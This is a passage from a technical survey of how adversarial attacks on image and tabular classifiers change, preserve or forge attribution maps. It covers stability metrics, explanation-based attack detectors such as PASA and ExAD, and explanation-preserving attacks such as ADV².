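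Moving each of the linear model's three inputs up or down by 0.1 gives eight possible perturbations. All eight change gradient times input by an ℓ1 distance of 0.35, but only two flip the prediction. The distance of 0.35 after FGSM is therefore not evidence of an attack, even though it equals the change in the score.

Random noise can also disturb maps on real networks. Kamath and colleagues added random-sign noise to ImageNet photographs and compared a normally trained ResNet-50's explanations with and without it. The top 1,000 pixels overlapped by an average of only 0.38 for the plain gradient and 0.26 for Integrated Gradients. They also found that random noise could appear as strong as attacks designed to change explanations when measured by the usual metrics. An attack that reduced the overlap to 0.25 might seem severe even though it changed this model's Integrated Gradients maps hardly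 more than noise does.

Noise seldom flips a prediction, so if an attack and noise change an explanation by different amounts, the cause could be either the flip or the direction of the attack. Reversing the FGSM step helps to separate these causes, because the reversed step has the same size and lies along the same line but usually strengthens the original prediction.

Explanation methods that use random sampling also need a run on the unchanged input, to show how much their explanations vary without an attack. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025), a study of LIME on text, found that attacks judged by Kendall's measure succeeded almost 100% of the time, mainly because LIME's output varies between runs. The attacks themselves contributed little.

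A noise control measures the typical change in an explanation rather than the worst case. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) stress in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* that random and adversarial changes are fundamentally different, so an explanation that is stable under noise may still fail under an attack aimed at it.

### Should an explanation stay stable when the prediction changes?

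The usual argument that explanations should be stable assumes that the prediction hasn't changed. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, state as an axiom that explanations should be similar if both the inputs and the outputs are similar. The axiom doesn't apply when an attack flips the prediction, because the outputs are no longer similar. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar go further and call a comparison across different predicted classes ill-posed, because an attribution map explains a specific prediction. That is too strong if the researcher keeps the explained class fixed, since both maps then explain the same class.

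A good explanation need not change when the prediction flips. The linear model's gradient describes how the score responds to each input, and it is the same on both sides of the decision boundary. Gradient times input describes how much each input contributes to the current score, so it does change. Both maps are exact. The second map changes gradually across the boundary. The smallest ℓ∞ change that reaches the boundary, 0.057 per input, moves this map by an ℓ1 distance of 0.20, and a slightly smaller change moves it by almost as much without flipping the prediction.

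If the map explains the predicted class instead, the distance jumps from 0.20 to 1.11 as the input crosses the boundary. A user can infer from such a large jump that the prediction has changed, but the predicted label already shows this.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model may want a precise record of every influence on the output, including background noise that matters for one image but not the next. Someone studying the subject of the images, such as a disease, needs the features that the model uses consistently. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that explanations for this second purpose may need to be more stable than the model itself.

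A constant map, the same for every input, has the lowest possible max-sensitivity, so Yeh and colleagues pair that metric with infidelity, which measures how badly a map predicts the effect of changing the input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{I} \Big[ \big( I^\top E(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I)) \big)^2 \Big] .$$

Here $f$ is the model's output and $I$ is a random change drawn from a distribution the researcher chooses. The gradient of the linear model has zero infidelity at every input, so its perfect stability is genuine. A map that gave the same wrong weights at every input would be just as stable but have positive infidelity for most choices of $I$.

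Stability and faithfulness can improve together. On MNIST, Yeh and colleagues found that SmoothGrad lowered the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Kiourti and colleagues, using a different measure of faithfulness, found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but the least faithful. The measures and models differ too much to say which result is more general. Still, a stability score alone isn't enough to tell a reliable explanation from one that has stopped responding to the model.

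## Do explanations change when an ordinary attack changes the prediction?

FGSM and PGD are designed only to cause a wrong prediction, so any change they cause in an attribution map is a side effect. Experiments on image classifiers have produced different estimates of its size. One study found almost no change, while another found that successful attacks replaced over 40% of a map's most important regions. Much of the variation comes from differences in what the researchers compared each map with and which class the map explained.

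### Comparing maps with the object

Nur and Sadat (2024), in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, tested GradCAM, SmoothGrad and LIME on 189 ImageNet photographs. They attacked EfficientNetV2B0, a pre-trained convolutional network, with FGSM and with 10 steps of the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start. Both attacks had a budget of 2.5%. They used the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects, to produce an object mask for each photograph, and discarded photographs that had several objects or a poor mask. Before and after each attack, they measured the IoU between the mask and the 15% of pixels with the highest attribution.

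| | Accuracy | GradCAM IoU | LIME IoU | SmoothGrad IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.94% | 34.66% | 24.78% | 19.83% |
| FGSM | 58.73% | 33.67% | 24.57% | 19.63% |
| BIM | 45.50% | 32.75% | 24.63% | 19.46% |

BIM halved the accuracy but lowered GradCAM's overlap with the object by less than 2 points, and the overlap for the other two methods hardly changed. The root mean square error between map and mask rose by at most 1.1 points.

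Nur and Sadat conclude that these metrics may not be sensitive enough to reveal an attack. This is a better interpretation than saying the explanations were stable, because the experiment never directly compares an image's maps from before and after the attack. A map could move from one half of the object to the other and keep the same IoU.

The averages also include many images whose prediction did not change. The model still classified about 111 of the 189 images correctly after FGSM and about 86 after BIM. Including these images doesn't fully explain why the averages changed so little. Even if GradCAM's whole loss under BIM came from the roughly 84 images that the attack made the model misclassify, those images would have lost only about 4 points on average.

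The attack was probably weak, too. If the budget is 2.5% of the pixel range, it is about 6/255, and an iterative attack of that size usually removes nearly all of an undefended network's accuracy. Accuracy under BIM was still 45.5%, so its steps may have been too small or too few. The choice of photographs could also have kept the maps from moving. All the selected classes are animals, many of them similar species, and when an attack changes the prediction from one bird to another, the map is likely to stay on the bird.

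The two measures also conflict for SmoothGrad, which has the worst IoU of the three methods but the lowest error. If every map marked the same number of pixels, a higher IoU on a given image would always mean a lower error. The maps of the three methods therefore probably differed in size or format, which casts some doubt on them.

### Comparing maps before and after an attack

Wu, Sang and colleagues (2022) made the direct comparison on a much larger scale in *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Activation Rectification and Preservation*. They used the 38,245 ImageNet validation images that InceptionV3, a convolutional network, classified correctly. They attacked these images with a targeted version of FGSM that takes one step towards the class to which the model gives the lowest probability. The attack changed the prediction for 74.1% of the images.

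On this network GradCAM produces an 8 by 8 grid. Wu and colleagues selected the highest-scoring cells before and after the attack and computed the IoU of the two sets, separately for images whose prediction flipped and images whose prediction held:

| | Top 5 cells | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction flipped | 0.393 | 0.490 | 0.609 | 0.676 |
| Prediction held | 0.574 | 0.677 | 0.766 | 0.807 |

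An IoU of 0.393 means that roughly 2.8 of the top five cells stayed the same, and 0.574 means about 3.6. The maps therefore changed whether or not the prediction flipped. The scores rise with the number of cells partly because larger sets overlap more by chance. Two random sets of five cells would have an IoU of about 0.04, compared with about 0.31 for two random sets of 30.

LIME showed the same pattern, with lower IoU values. With its top eight image segments, the IoU was 0.138 for flipped predictions and 0.212 for the rest. With ten segments, the values were 0.159 and 0.241.

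Wu and colleagues also observed in example images that successful attacks tend to scatter the GradCAM map. They suggest that an attack misleads the model by distracting and scattering its attention. The data fit this explanation but don't establish it. The attack changes the internal values and gradients used to compute both the logits and the map, so the map could change along with the prediction without causing the prediction to change.

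Even before the attack, the IoU between the GradCAM region and a box around the object was lower for images whose predictions later flipped (0.647) than for those whose predictions held (0.701). The attack succeeded on 82.8% of the 5,857 images where this IoU was below 0.5. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from the kind of image rather than the flip. A fairer comparison would follow the same image as the attack budget grows and check whether its map changes abruptly when the prediction changes.

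### The class that the map explains

An experiment on CIFAR-10 may explain why GradCAM can look stable in one study and unstable in another. In *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, Kotyan and Vargas (2021) attacked a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, and drew separate maps for the predicted class, the true class and the wrong class that the attack produced.

When PGD changed the prediction, GradCAM's map for the wrong class moved towards the region that had supported the correct class on the original image, and its map for the correct class became strongly distorted. A user who looks only at the map for the predicted class would therefore see the same part of the picture highlighted before and after the attack, but as evidence for a different label.

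Kotyan and Vargas also tested a pixel attack, which changes a few pixels by a large amount and uses no gradients. Its effect was almost the opposite of the PGD attack's, as the true class's map hardly changed while the wrong class's map moved towards or away from the altered pixels. Comparing only the true class's maps before and after an attack would therefore reveal the PGD attack but mostly miss the pixel attack.

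Kotyan and Vargas computed their saliency maps with guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that passes back only positive signals. Under PGD, these maps became more diffuse for both the true class and the wrong one. That similarity may come from guided backpropagation itself, since Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map*, point out that it produces almost identical maps for different classes.

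Kotyan and Vargas compared their maps by eye and give no similarity scores, so their results can't show how often each pattern occurs. The results still offer a plausible way to reconcile the two larger studies. Nur and Sadat describe their maps as explanations of the model's predictions on the attacked images, which suggests that they explained the new class. The example maps in Wu and colleagues' paper appear to be for the true label. If their averages also use maps for the true label, we would expect the larger movement they found.

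### Tests on security and medical data

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) ran similar tests on tabular security data, such as the features of web addresses that may be phishing sites. They attacked a small neural network with FGSM and PGD and measured the average absolute change in each feature's SHAP score. The change grew with the attack budget and was concentrated in a few features, mostly those with the largest input gradients.

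A linear model would behave the same way. Under FGSM, each of its SHAP scores changes by ε times the size of the feature's weight, whether or not the prediction flips, and its gradient-times-input scores change by the same amount. So a change in SHAP scores under attack is not a sign that anything is wrong with SHAP.

PGD did less damage than FGSM in the main tests, which is a reason to doubt how the attack was set up. Rajhans and Khawarev used ten steps of 0.01, so PGD could move a feature by at most 0.1, even though the largest budget allowed 0.3. With steps of 0.05 or more, PGD became stronger than FGSM. Any explanation drift they measured with the smaller steps probably understates the drift PGD can cause.

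They also tested two models built from decision trees: random forests, which average many trees, and XGBoost, which adds up many small corrections. To summarise the drift, they introduced the Explainability Stability Index,

$$\mathrm{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \frac{\bar{D}(\varepsilon)}{\bar{D}(\varepsilon_{\max})}\, d\varepsilon ,$$

where $\bar{D}(\varepsilon)$ is the average change in SHAP scores at budget ε. XGBoost scored between 0.056 and 0.159 on four datasets, and random forests between 0.140 and 0.287. Rajhans and Khawarev take this as evidence that XGBoost's explanations are less stable.

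The index doesn't support that comparison, because it divides each model's drift by that model's own maximum. Doubling every change in the SHAP scores would leave the index unchanged. It measures how early the drift occurs. Steady growth gives 0.5, and a lower score means most of the drift appears at small budgets. With the ten budgets in the study, a drift that reached its full size at the first step and then stayed level would score 0.056, which is XGBoost's lowest result. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge that the index is relative. The raw changes can't be compared between the models either, because the SHAP scores are in log-odds for XGBoost and in probabilities for random forests.

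The XGBoost result is more useful as a noise control. It comes from ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from small changes in the model's output. A tree model's output is flat between its thresholds, so the estimates are close to zero and the attack's steps become nearly random. On the phishing data, XGBoost's average accuracy was 98.1% without an attack and 98.0% under ZOO, yet the SHAP scores still drifted, almost entirely without flipped predictions. The model was far from robust, since Square Attack lowered its average accuracy to 36.2%.

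*Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, by Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, compares ten explanation methods on three datasets. Its attacks keep the prediction the same, so the results don't show how explanations change when the prediction does. In its tests with natural noise, such as JPEG compression, the ranking of methods depended on the measure, because some methods kept the important region in place while others better preserved the scores of individual pixels.

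A map that changes a lot under attack may also be working as intended. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (Sengupta and Anastasio, 2026) splits a medical image into two parts. The first lies along the directions in which a small change would alter the model's probabilities most, and the second is the remainder. With two classes there is only one such direction, the gradient of the margin, and it is also the most damaging direction for a small ℓ2 attack. The paper presents the first part as a description of local sensitivity, not as a map of relevant anatomy. If an attack moves the image to a point where the gradient is different, the first part should change too.

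### Detecting attacks from explanations

If attacks disturb explanations in a consistent way, a detector should be able to recognise attacked inputs from their explanation maps. Because a detector never receives the original image, it can't compare the maps from before and after the attack and has to look for other signs.

Ye and colleagues used GradCAM to build an early detector of adversarial attacks. They assumed that the highlighted region covers the main subject in a clean image but may lie elsewhere in an attacked one. Their detector modifies the input using the highlighted region and added noise, then flags the input if the model's prediction changes. It generally detected over 80% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This isn't strong evidence that the region moved, because the noise is meant to break up the adversarial change and could alter the prediction even if the region stayed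 in place.

*PASA* uses noise more directly. Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, add Gaussian noise to an input $x$ to get a copy $x'$ and compute two numbers:

$$\delta_1 = \lVert z(x') - z(x) \rVert_1 , \qquad \delta_2 = \lVert \mathrm{IG}(x') - \mathrm{IG}(x) \rVert_1 .$$

The detector adds noise to an input and measures how much the logits and the Integrated Gradients map change. It flags the input if either change falls outside a range learned from 5,000 clean images. Noise changes the logits and the map more for attacked images than for clean ones on MNIST, but less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Bhusal and colleagues attribute the smaller changes to attacked images often ending up far from the decision boundary, where noise has little effect, while clean images lie closer to it.

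The two numbers partly measure the same thing. Because Integrated Gradients is complete, $\delta_2$ can't be smaller than the change in the explained class's logit, as long as the class stays the same. Bhusal and colleagues show that for a single-layer network, the whole map scales with the change in output. With a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the map alone did almost as well as both numbers together. With a VGG network on CIFAR-10, the logits did better than the map, and on ImageNet the combination clearly beat either one.

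They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. With a budget of 8/255, the results were:

| Dataset and model | FGSM | PGD | BIM | Average, all attacks and budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
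| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.79 |

The averages are higher than many of the other figures because they include attacks with budgets of up to 64/255, and larger attacks are easier to detect. A detector can also have a high AUC but miss most attacks when few false alarms are allowed. With a threshold set for 1% false alarms, PASA caught only 12.8% of PGD attacks at 8/255 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, compared with 99.1% on the ImageNet ResNet.

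PASA's AUC on the ImageNet ResNet is 0.97 for PGD and 0.37 for BIM, although the two attacks are nearly the same. The main differences are that PGD had a random start and 40 steps, while BIM had 10. The signal that PASA uses must therefore depend on details of the search and not just on whether the prediction flipped. PASA also did poorly on ℓ2 attacks, with an AUC of 0.59 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, although the attacks in that test changed the images much less than the ℓ∞ attacks did. Bhusal and colleagues call the detector unsupervised because it learns its thresholds from clean images, but they used attacked images to choose the amount of noise.

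Their comparison also tests whether attacks spread out the scores in an explanation. One rival detector uses the interquartile range of the Integrated Gradients scores. Its average AUC was 0.90 on MNIST but only 0.51 and 0.61 on the two CIFAR-10 models and 0.45 and 0.47 on the two ImageNet models. At 64/255 on the ImageNet ResNet, its AUC was 0.74 for PGD and 0.18 for BIM, so two similar attacks shifted the interquartile range in opposite directions. At least for Integrated Gradients, a wider spread of scores is not a reliable sign of an attack on colour photographs.

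### Is the map normal for the predicted class?

*ExAD* (Vardhan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) takes a different approach and checks whether a map looks normal for the class the model has predicted. It uses five explanation methods:

- gradient times input;
- Integrated Gradients;
- guided backpropagation;
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer;
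- pattern attribution, which modifies LRP with patterns learned from data.

A small network for each class and method learns what normal maps look like. The system flags an input if any of the five networks for the predicted class classifies the input's map as abnormal. Vardhan and colleagues also tried the plain gradient but dropped it because it performed badly.

On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, ExAD detected 98 to 100% of the successful adversarial examples from six attacks, including BIM and three versions of C&W. It wrongly flagged about 1% of clean images. A version trained only on clean images did equally well, so the result doesn't depend on having seen the attacks. BIM had a very large budget of 0.3, but the ℓ∞ C&W attacks made much smaller changes and were no harder to detect.

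These rates are far better than PASA's, but they don't show that the attack changed the map. If an attack makes the model call a sandal a shirt, a map that still follows the outline of the sandal is abnormal for a shirt. ExAD could therefore succeed because the map stayed the same, so its results are compatible with the small changes Nur and Sadat found.

The detector may also be working as a second classifier. Gradient times input and guided backpropagation preserve many of the image's edges, so a network trained on these maps could learn to recognise the object itself. Giving the same network the original image instead of the map would test this. It is also unclear how ExAD handles ordinary mistakes, because Vardhan and colleagues counted false alarms only on clean images that the model classified correctly. A clean sandal that the model mistakes for a shirt might also trigger the alarm,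 which would mean that ExAD detects wrong predictions in general rather than attacks specifically.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Both teams tested attackers who knew how the detector worked. Bhusal and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 ResNet using PGD with a budget of 0.1. They added terms to PGD's loss that keep the Integrated Gradients map, the logits or both close to those of the original image. Every version of the attack still fooled the model on all 1,000 images.

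| Attack | PASA's AUC | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 0.98 | 0.065 |
| Also preserves the map | 0.75 | 26.21 |
| Also preserves the logits | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Also preserves both | 0.69 | 28.33 |

Bhusal and colleagues emphasise that the map-preserving attack, which follows an earlier method called ADV², took about 400 times as long as ordinary PGD. But an attacker doesn't need to preserve the map, because preserving the logits alone weakened the detector just as much and took a third of a second. Even with the slower attack, the average IoU with the original maps was only 43%. Bhusal and colleagues take the remaining difference as a sign that Integrated Gradients can still help to expose attacks. An AUC of 0.69 is better than guessing, but too low for reliable detection.

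To attack ExAD, the attacker first creates an ordinary adversarial example, then adjusts the image until its explanation map resembles that of a real member of the target class, while keeping the model's output about the same. This usually defeated the detector for the targeted method. When the attacker targeted gradient times input, for example, that method's detector caught only 19.41% of the images. The attacks also carried over to similar methods. When the attacker targeted LRP, the guided-backpropagation detector caught only 17.82% of the images.

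Attacks on Integrated Gradients or gradient times input had much less effect on the other three detectors, which each still caught over 85% of the images. The full system flags an image if any one detector does, so its detection rate ranged from 88.61% when the attacker targeted pattern attribution to 99.67% when the attacker targeted Integrated Gradients.

Vardhan and colleagues also tried to fool all five methods at once, but the search made little progress and often ran out of memory. They acknowledge that a better attack may succeed. Their search is needlessly restrictive because it tries to match one particular normal map for each method, while an attacker only needs maps that the detectors accept. An attack that directly lowered the detectors' scores would have many more possible solutions. As with the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, one failed search doesn't show that every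 attack would fail.

### Which explainers move most?

Which explanation method changes most depends on the measure. Nur and Sadat measured how much each explanation overlapped with the object. GradCAM changed most, losing 1.91 points under BIM, compared with 0.37 for SmoothGrad and 0.15 for LIME. Wu and colleagues measured overlap with the map from before the attack, and LIME changed more than GradCAM. When the prediction flipped, the IoU was 0.138 for LIME and 0.393 for GradCAM.

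The second comparison is more relevant, but it still exaggerates how much the flip affects LIME. LIME's overlap was already down to 0.212 when the prediction held. LIME also varies from run to run, and its image segments aren't comparable with GradCAM's grid cells. When the prediction flipped, overlap was about 35% lower for LIME and 32% lower for GradCAM's top five cells than when it held. By this measure, a flip affects the two methods about equally, and LIME is less stable even when the prediction holds.

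When an attack changes the scores of the true class and the new class, the maps from complete methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, must change for both classes. GradCAM has no such constraint, so its map for the predicted class can keep highlighting the object while the label changes, as Kotyan and Vargas observed under PGD.

The image studies' findings can therefore all be correct. After a successful attack, a GradCAM map of the predicted class may still cover the object, while the true class's map has changed greatly and a detector flags the new map as abnormal for its label. This is still a hypothesis, because none of these studies measured all three on the same images. SmoothGrad is the least certain case, because the only figures for it are Nur and Sadat's comparisons with object masks, which would miss any movement within the object.

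## Can an attacker change the prediction and keep the explanation?

An attacker can change the prediction and keep the explanation for most of the explanation methods that researchers have attacked. An explanation-preserving attack can force a chosen wrong class while the attribution map looks much the same. Complete methods set a mathematical limit on this, because their raw scores must change by a minimum amount when the prediction flips. But the scores' total can change while the map still highlights the same pixels, so the limit prevents fewer attacks than it seems to.

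### The joint loss

The best-known attack of this kind is ADV², which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*. It is also the basis of the map-preserving attack that weakened PASA. The attacker chooses a target class $t$ and a target map $m$, then minimises

$$-\log p_t(x') + \lambda \lVert E(x') - m \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to } \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon ,$$

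where $E(x')$ is the attribution map of the altered image. The first term is the loss of an ordinary targeted PGD attack. The second measures how far the map is from the target, and λ sets the balance between them. To preserve the explanation, the attacker uses the original image's map as $m$. Any other choice of $m$ makes this a dual attack.

The attacker runs PGD on the whole loss, which requires full access to both the classifier and the explanation method. Zhang and colleagues found it faster to make the prediction wrong first, with about 400 steps of ordinary PGD, and only then add the second term to restore the map.

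Their maps explain whatever class the model predicts, so the original map explains the old class and the map after the attack explains the new one. A user would make the same comparison, and it matters later for the mathematical limit.

### Why ReLU networks need smoothing

The joint loss is hard to optimise with PGD when the map is the plain gradient of a ReLU network. As Sarpong and Commey note, that map is constant within each linear piece. To move the map towards its target, PGD uses the map's derivative with respect to the image. This is a second derivative of the class score, which is zero almost everywhere.

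For example, wherever $\max(0, 2x_1 - x_2)$ is positive, its gradient is (2, −1). If the attacker wants the map (1, −1), the squared distance is 1 everywhere in that region, so the attacker can't tell from it which way to move the input. Zhang and colleagues use the gradient of the class probability, so the softmax adds some curvature, but this curvature shrinks as the model becomes more certain.

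The map changes when a hidden unit switches on or off. The derivative of a ReLU unit is 0 for a negative input $z$ and 1 for a positive one. During backpropagation, Zhang and colleagues replace this step with

$$h(z) = \begin{cases} 1 + z/\sqrt{z^2+\tau} & z < 0 \\ z/\sqrt{z^2+\tau} & z \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

with τ = 0.0001. At $z$ = 0.05, the value of $h$ is 0.98 and its slope is 0.75. At $z$ = 1, the slope is only about 0.0001. The search therefore gets its strongest signal from units that are close to switching, which are the ones that a small change to the image can flip. The formula fits poorly within about 0.01 of zero, where it jumps from 1 to 0, but it worked much better than either a sigmoid curve or the true derivative.

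Smoothing resembles BPDA, and the same caution applies. A researcher who attacked gradient maps without smoothing might conclude that the maps are stable when the search had no useful gradient to follow.

### Four kinds of explainer

Zhang and colleagues attacked four explanation methods that work in different ways:

- The plain gradient needs the smoothing described above. They also soften the target label slightly, because the cross-entropy gradient vanishes once the model is certain of the target class.
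- CAM needs no special treatment. Its class weights are fixed, and the grids it adds together respond to the image in the ordinary way.
- RTS is a separate network that learns in advance to predict a map in a single pass. Attacking only its output often failed, so they added a term for the internal features from which RTS builds the map.
- MASK runs a new search for each image, looking for a small region that lowers the class probability when noise replaces it. The attack alternates between updating the mask and updating the image, and periodically runs MASK itself to correct its estimate of the map.

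The CAM attack also works on GradCAM, the method that Hahnemann and colleagues chose for their explanation-preserving attacks. GradCAM's weights are gradients and hardly respond to a small change, but its grids do respond.

### How well ADV² works

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each of two classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, with a budget of about 8/255 and random target classes. The distances below are the average absolute difference per pixel between the maps before and after the attack, on a scale from 0 to 1.

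| Explainer | Classifier | ADV² success | Map distance, PGD | Map distance, ADV² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | ResNet-50 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| | DenseNet-169 | 100% | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| CAM | ResNet-50 | 100% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| | DenseNet-169 | 100% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| MASK | ResNet-50 | 98% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | DenseNet-169 | 96% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| RTS | ResNet-50 | 100% | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| | DenseNet-169 | 100% | 0.26 | 0.02 |

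Plain PGD succeeded on every image with ResNet-50, so preserving the map barely lowered the attacker's success rate. The model also gave the wrong target class an average probability of at least 0.98. GradCAM did no better than CAM. The distance fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the attack still succeeded every time.

The IoU between the regions highlighted before and after the attack shows the effect more clearly. On ResNet-50, the IoU for MASK was 0.21 under PGD and 0.65 under ADV². If the two regions are the same size, they share about 35% of their area under PGD and 79% under ADV². For RTS, the IoU was 0.29 under PGD and 0.93 under ADV².

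The plain gradient resisted the attack best, with the lowest IoU of the four under ADV² and the smallest proportional drop in distance. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the attack uses the gradient to change the prediction, which makes it hard to keep the gradient itself unchanged. The low distance of 0.04 is weak evidence that the map survived, since even PGD moved it by only 0.10. The paper gives no figures for random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the remaining change comes from the attack.

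The results also held for a medical classifier that identifies seven kinds of skin lesion. ADV² reduced the distance between CAM maps from 0.25 to 0.06, and the IoU was above 0.62 for all four explainers.

### Does a map that fools one explainer fool another?

Zhang and colleagues took images made to preserve one explainer's map and computed the other three explainers' maps for those images. Each row below shows how much one explainer's maps changed, first under plain PGD and then under ADV² aimed at each of the four explainers.

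| Maps from | Plain PGD | Aimed at plain gradient | Aimed at CAM | Aimed at MASK | Aimed at RTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

Most of the other maps changed about as much as they did under PGD. Preserving CAM also reduced the change in RTS from 0.22 to 0.13, but preserving MASK made CAM and especially RTS change more than they did under PGD.

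A second explainer could therefore expose an attack on the first. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker could add the second explainer to the loss. They did not test this, and the failed search against ExAD's five methods is not conclusive, so it is still unclear whether using several explainers together is much safer.

### The prediction-interpretation gap

Zhang and colleagues tested how independent the prediction and the map are. For each image, they chose a random wrong class and used a random rectangle or circle as the target map. On ResNet-50, the attack still forced the chosen class at least 99% of the time. With CAM, the resulting map was a distance of 0.04 from the target map and 0.50 from the original. With the plain gradient, the distances were 0.10 and 0.16, so the attack had much weaker control over that map.

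One proposed cause is a prediction-interpretation gap. Each explainer describes only one aspect of the classifier, such as its gradients or its late-layer features, so the attacker only has to preserve that aspect while changing the prediction. Attacks made for one explainer transfer poorly to others, which supports this account.

The experiments show that an attacker can set the class and the map separately, but they don't establish that the explainer is inaccurate. Raw CAM splits the class score exactly among the cells of a coarse grid, yet it was among the easiest methods to control. The altered image may make the network draw its evidence from the chosen patch, in which case the map accurately describes how the network classified that image. An ImageNet photograph at this resolution also has about 150,000 adjustable values, while a CAM grid on such a network has about 50 cells, so an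 attacker has plenty of freedom even if the explainer is accurate.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to close the gap by retraining RTS to produce different maps for an image and its ADV² version. The retrained RTS produced nearly the same maps as before for ordinary images, but ADV² could no longer preserve them. This makes RTS more useful for detecting attacks. The new maps may not explain the wrong predictions any better, though, because the training rewards any difference between the two maps.

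### Later versions

ADV² computes a new change for every image. *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (Ning, Dai and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a network to generate a single change that works on most images. Against DenseNet-121 on ImageNet, this change altered about 77% of predictions, about as many as ordinary universal attacks do. The explanation maps of the attacked images overlapped the original maps only slightly more than under the better of two ordinary attacks, with an IoU of 0.63 instead of 0.59 for CAM, 0.51 instead of 0.46 for GradCAM and 0.74 instead of 0.68 for RTS.

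These figures also show that an IoU above 0.5 with the original map is not evidence that an attack preserved it. Zhang and colleagues use this common threshold, which they borrow from object detection, to decide whether a map is plausible. In Ning and colleagues' tests with GradCAM, ordinary PGD reached 0.55 and 0.57 on two networks, although it isn't designed to preserve the map.

In *Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023), Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues applied the same change to all images of one class to make models classify them as another, such as dogs as geese. The attack worked on 74% of images on average and kept the IoU above 0.6 for CAM and the plain gradient, but not for MASK. The change was meant to affect only the chosen class, but the models also misclassified about a third of the images from other classes. *Unveiling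 Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023) reports similar CAM maps before and after an attack that needs no access to the model's internals.

### What completeness rules out

Zhang and colleagues noticed that Integrated Gradients should be harder to fool, because completeness requires the map's total change to be at least as large as the change in the class probability. Their proof uses a stand-in for the map, with the original image as the baseline, but the conclusion also follows from completeness if both maps share any fixed baseline. The limit is weak, however, because a probability can't change by more than 1, which is about 0.00002 per pixel when spread over the 50,176 pixels of a typical ImageNet input.

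In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) derived a stronger limit by using logits and looking at two classes at once. They started with a picture of a monkey that PGD had altered so that a network labeled it "fish". The attack weakened the map for "monkey" and strengthened the map for "fish", so they argued that a fair test has to include both.

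Let $y$ be the old class, $t$ the new class, and $E_c(x)$ the map for class $c$. In a complete map, the scores sum to the logit $z_c(x)$, apart from a fixed baseline that cancels when one map is subtracted from another. The proof has four steps.

1. If the old class's logit falls, the scores in its map must fall by the same total. The sum of the absolute changes can't be smaller than the change in the sum, so
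$$\lVert E_y(x) - E_y(x') \rVert_1 \ge z_y(x) - z_y(x') .$$
2. By the same argument, the map for the new class must change by at least the rise in its logit:
$$\lVert E_t(x') - E_t(x) \rVert_1 \ge z_t(x') - z_t(x) .$$
3. Adding these inequalities and dividing by 2 gives a limit on the average distance $D$:
$$D \ge \tfrac12 \big[ z_y(x) - z_t(x) \big] + \tfrac12 \big[ z_t(x') - z_y(x') \big] .$$
4. The last bracket can't be negative, because the attack has put the new class on top. Therefore
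$$D \ge \tfrac12 \big[ z_y(x) - z_t(x) \big] .$$

The average distance is at least half the original margin, whatever budget the attacker has. Suppose the logits are 6 and 2 before the attack. The margin is 4, so the average distance is at least 2. The table shows how different attacks would meet this limit. The first three end with the two logits tied, at the point where the prediction is about to flip.

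| Logits after the attack | Least change, old class's map | Least change, new class's map | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 and 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 and 9 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

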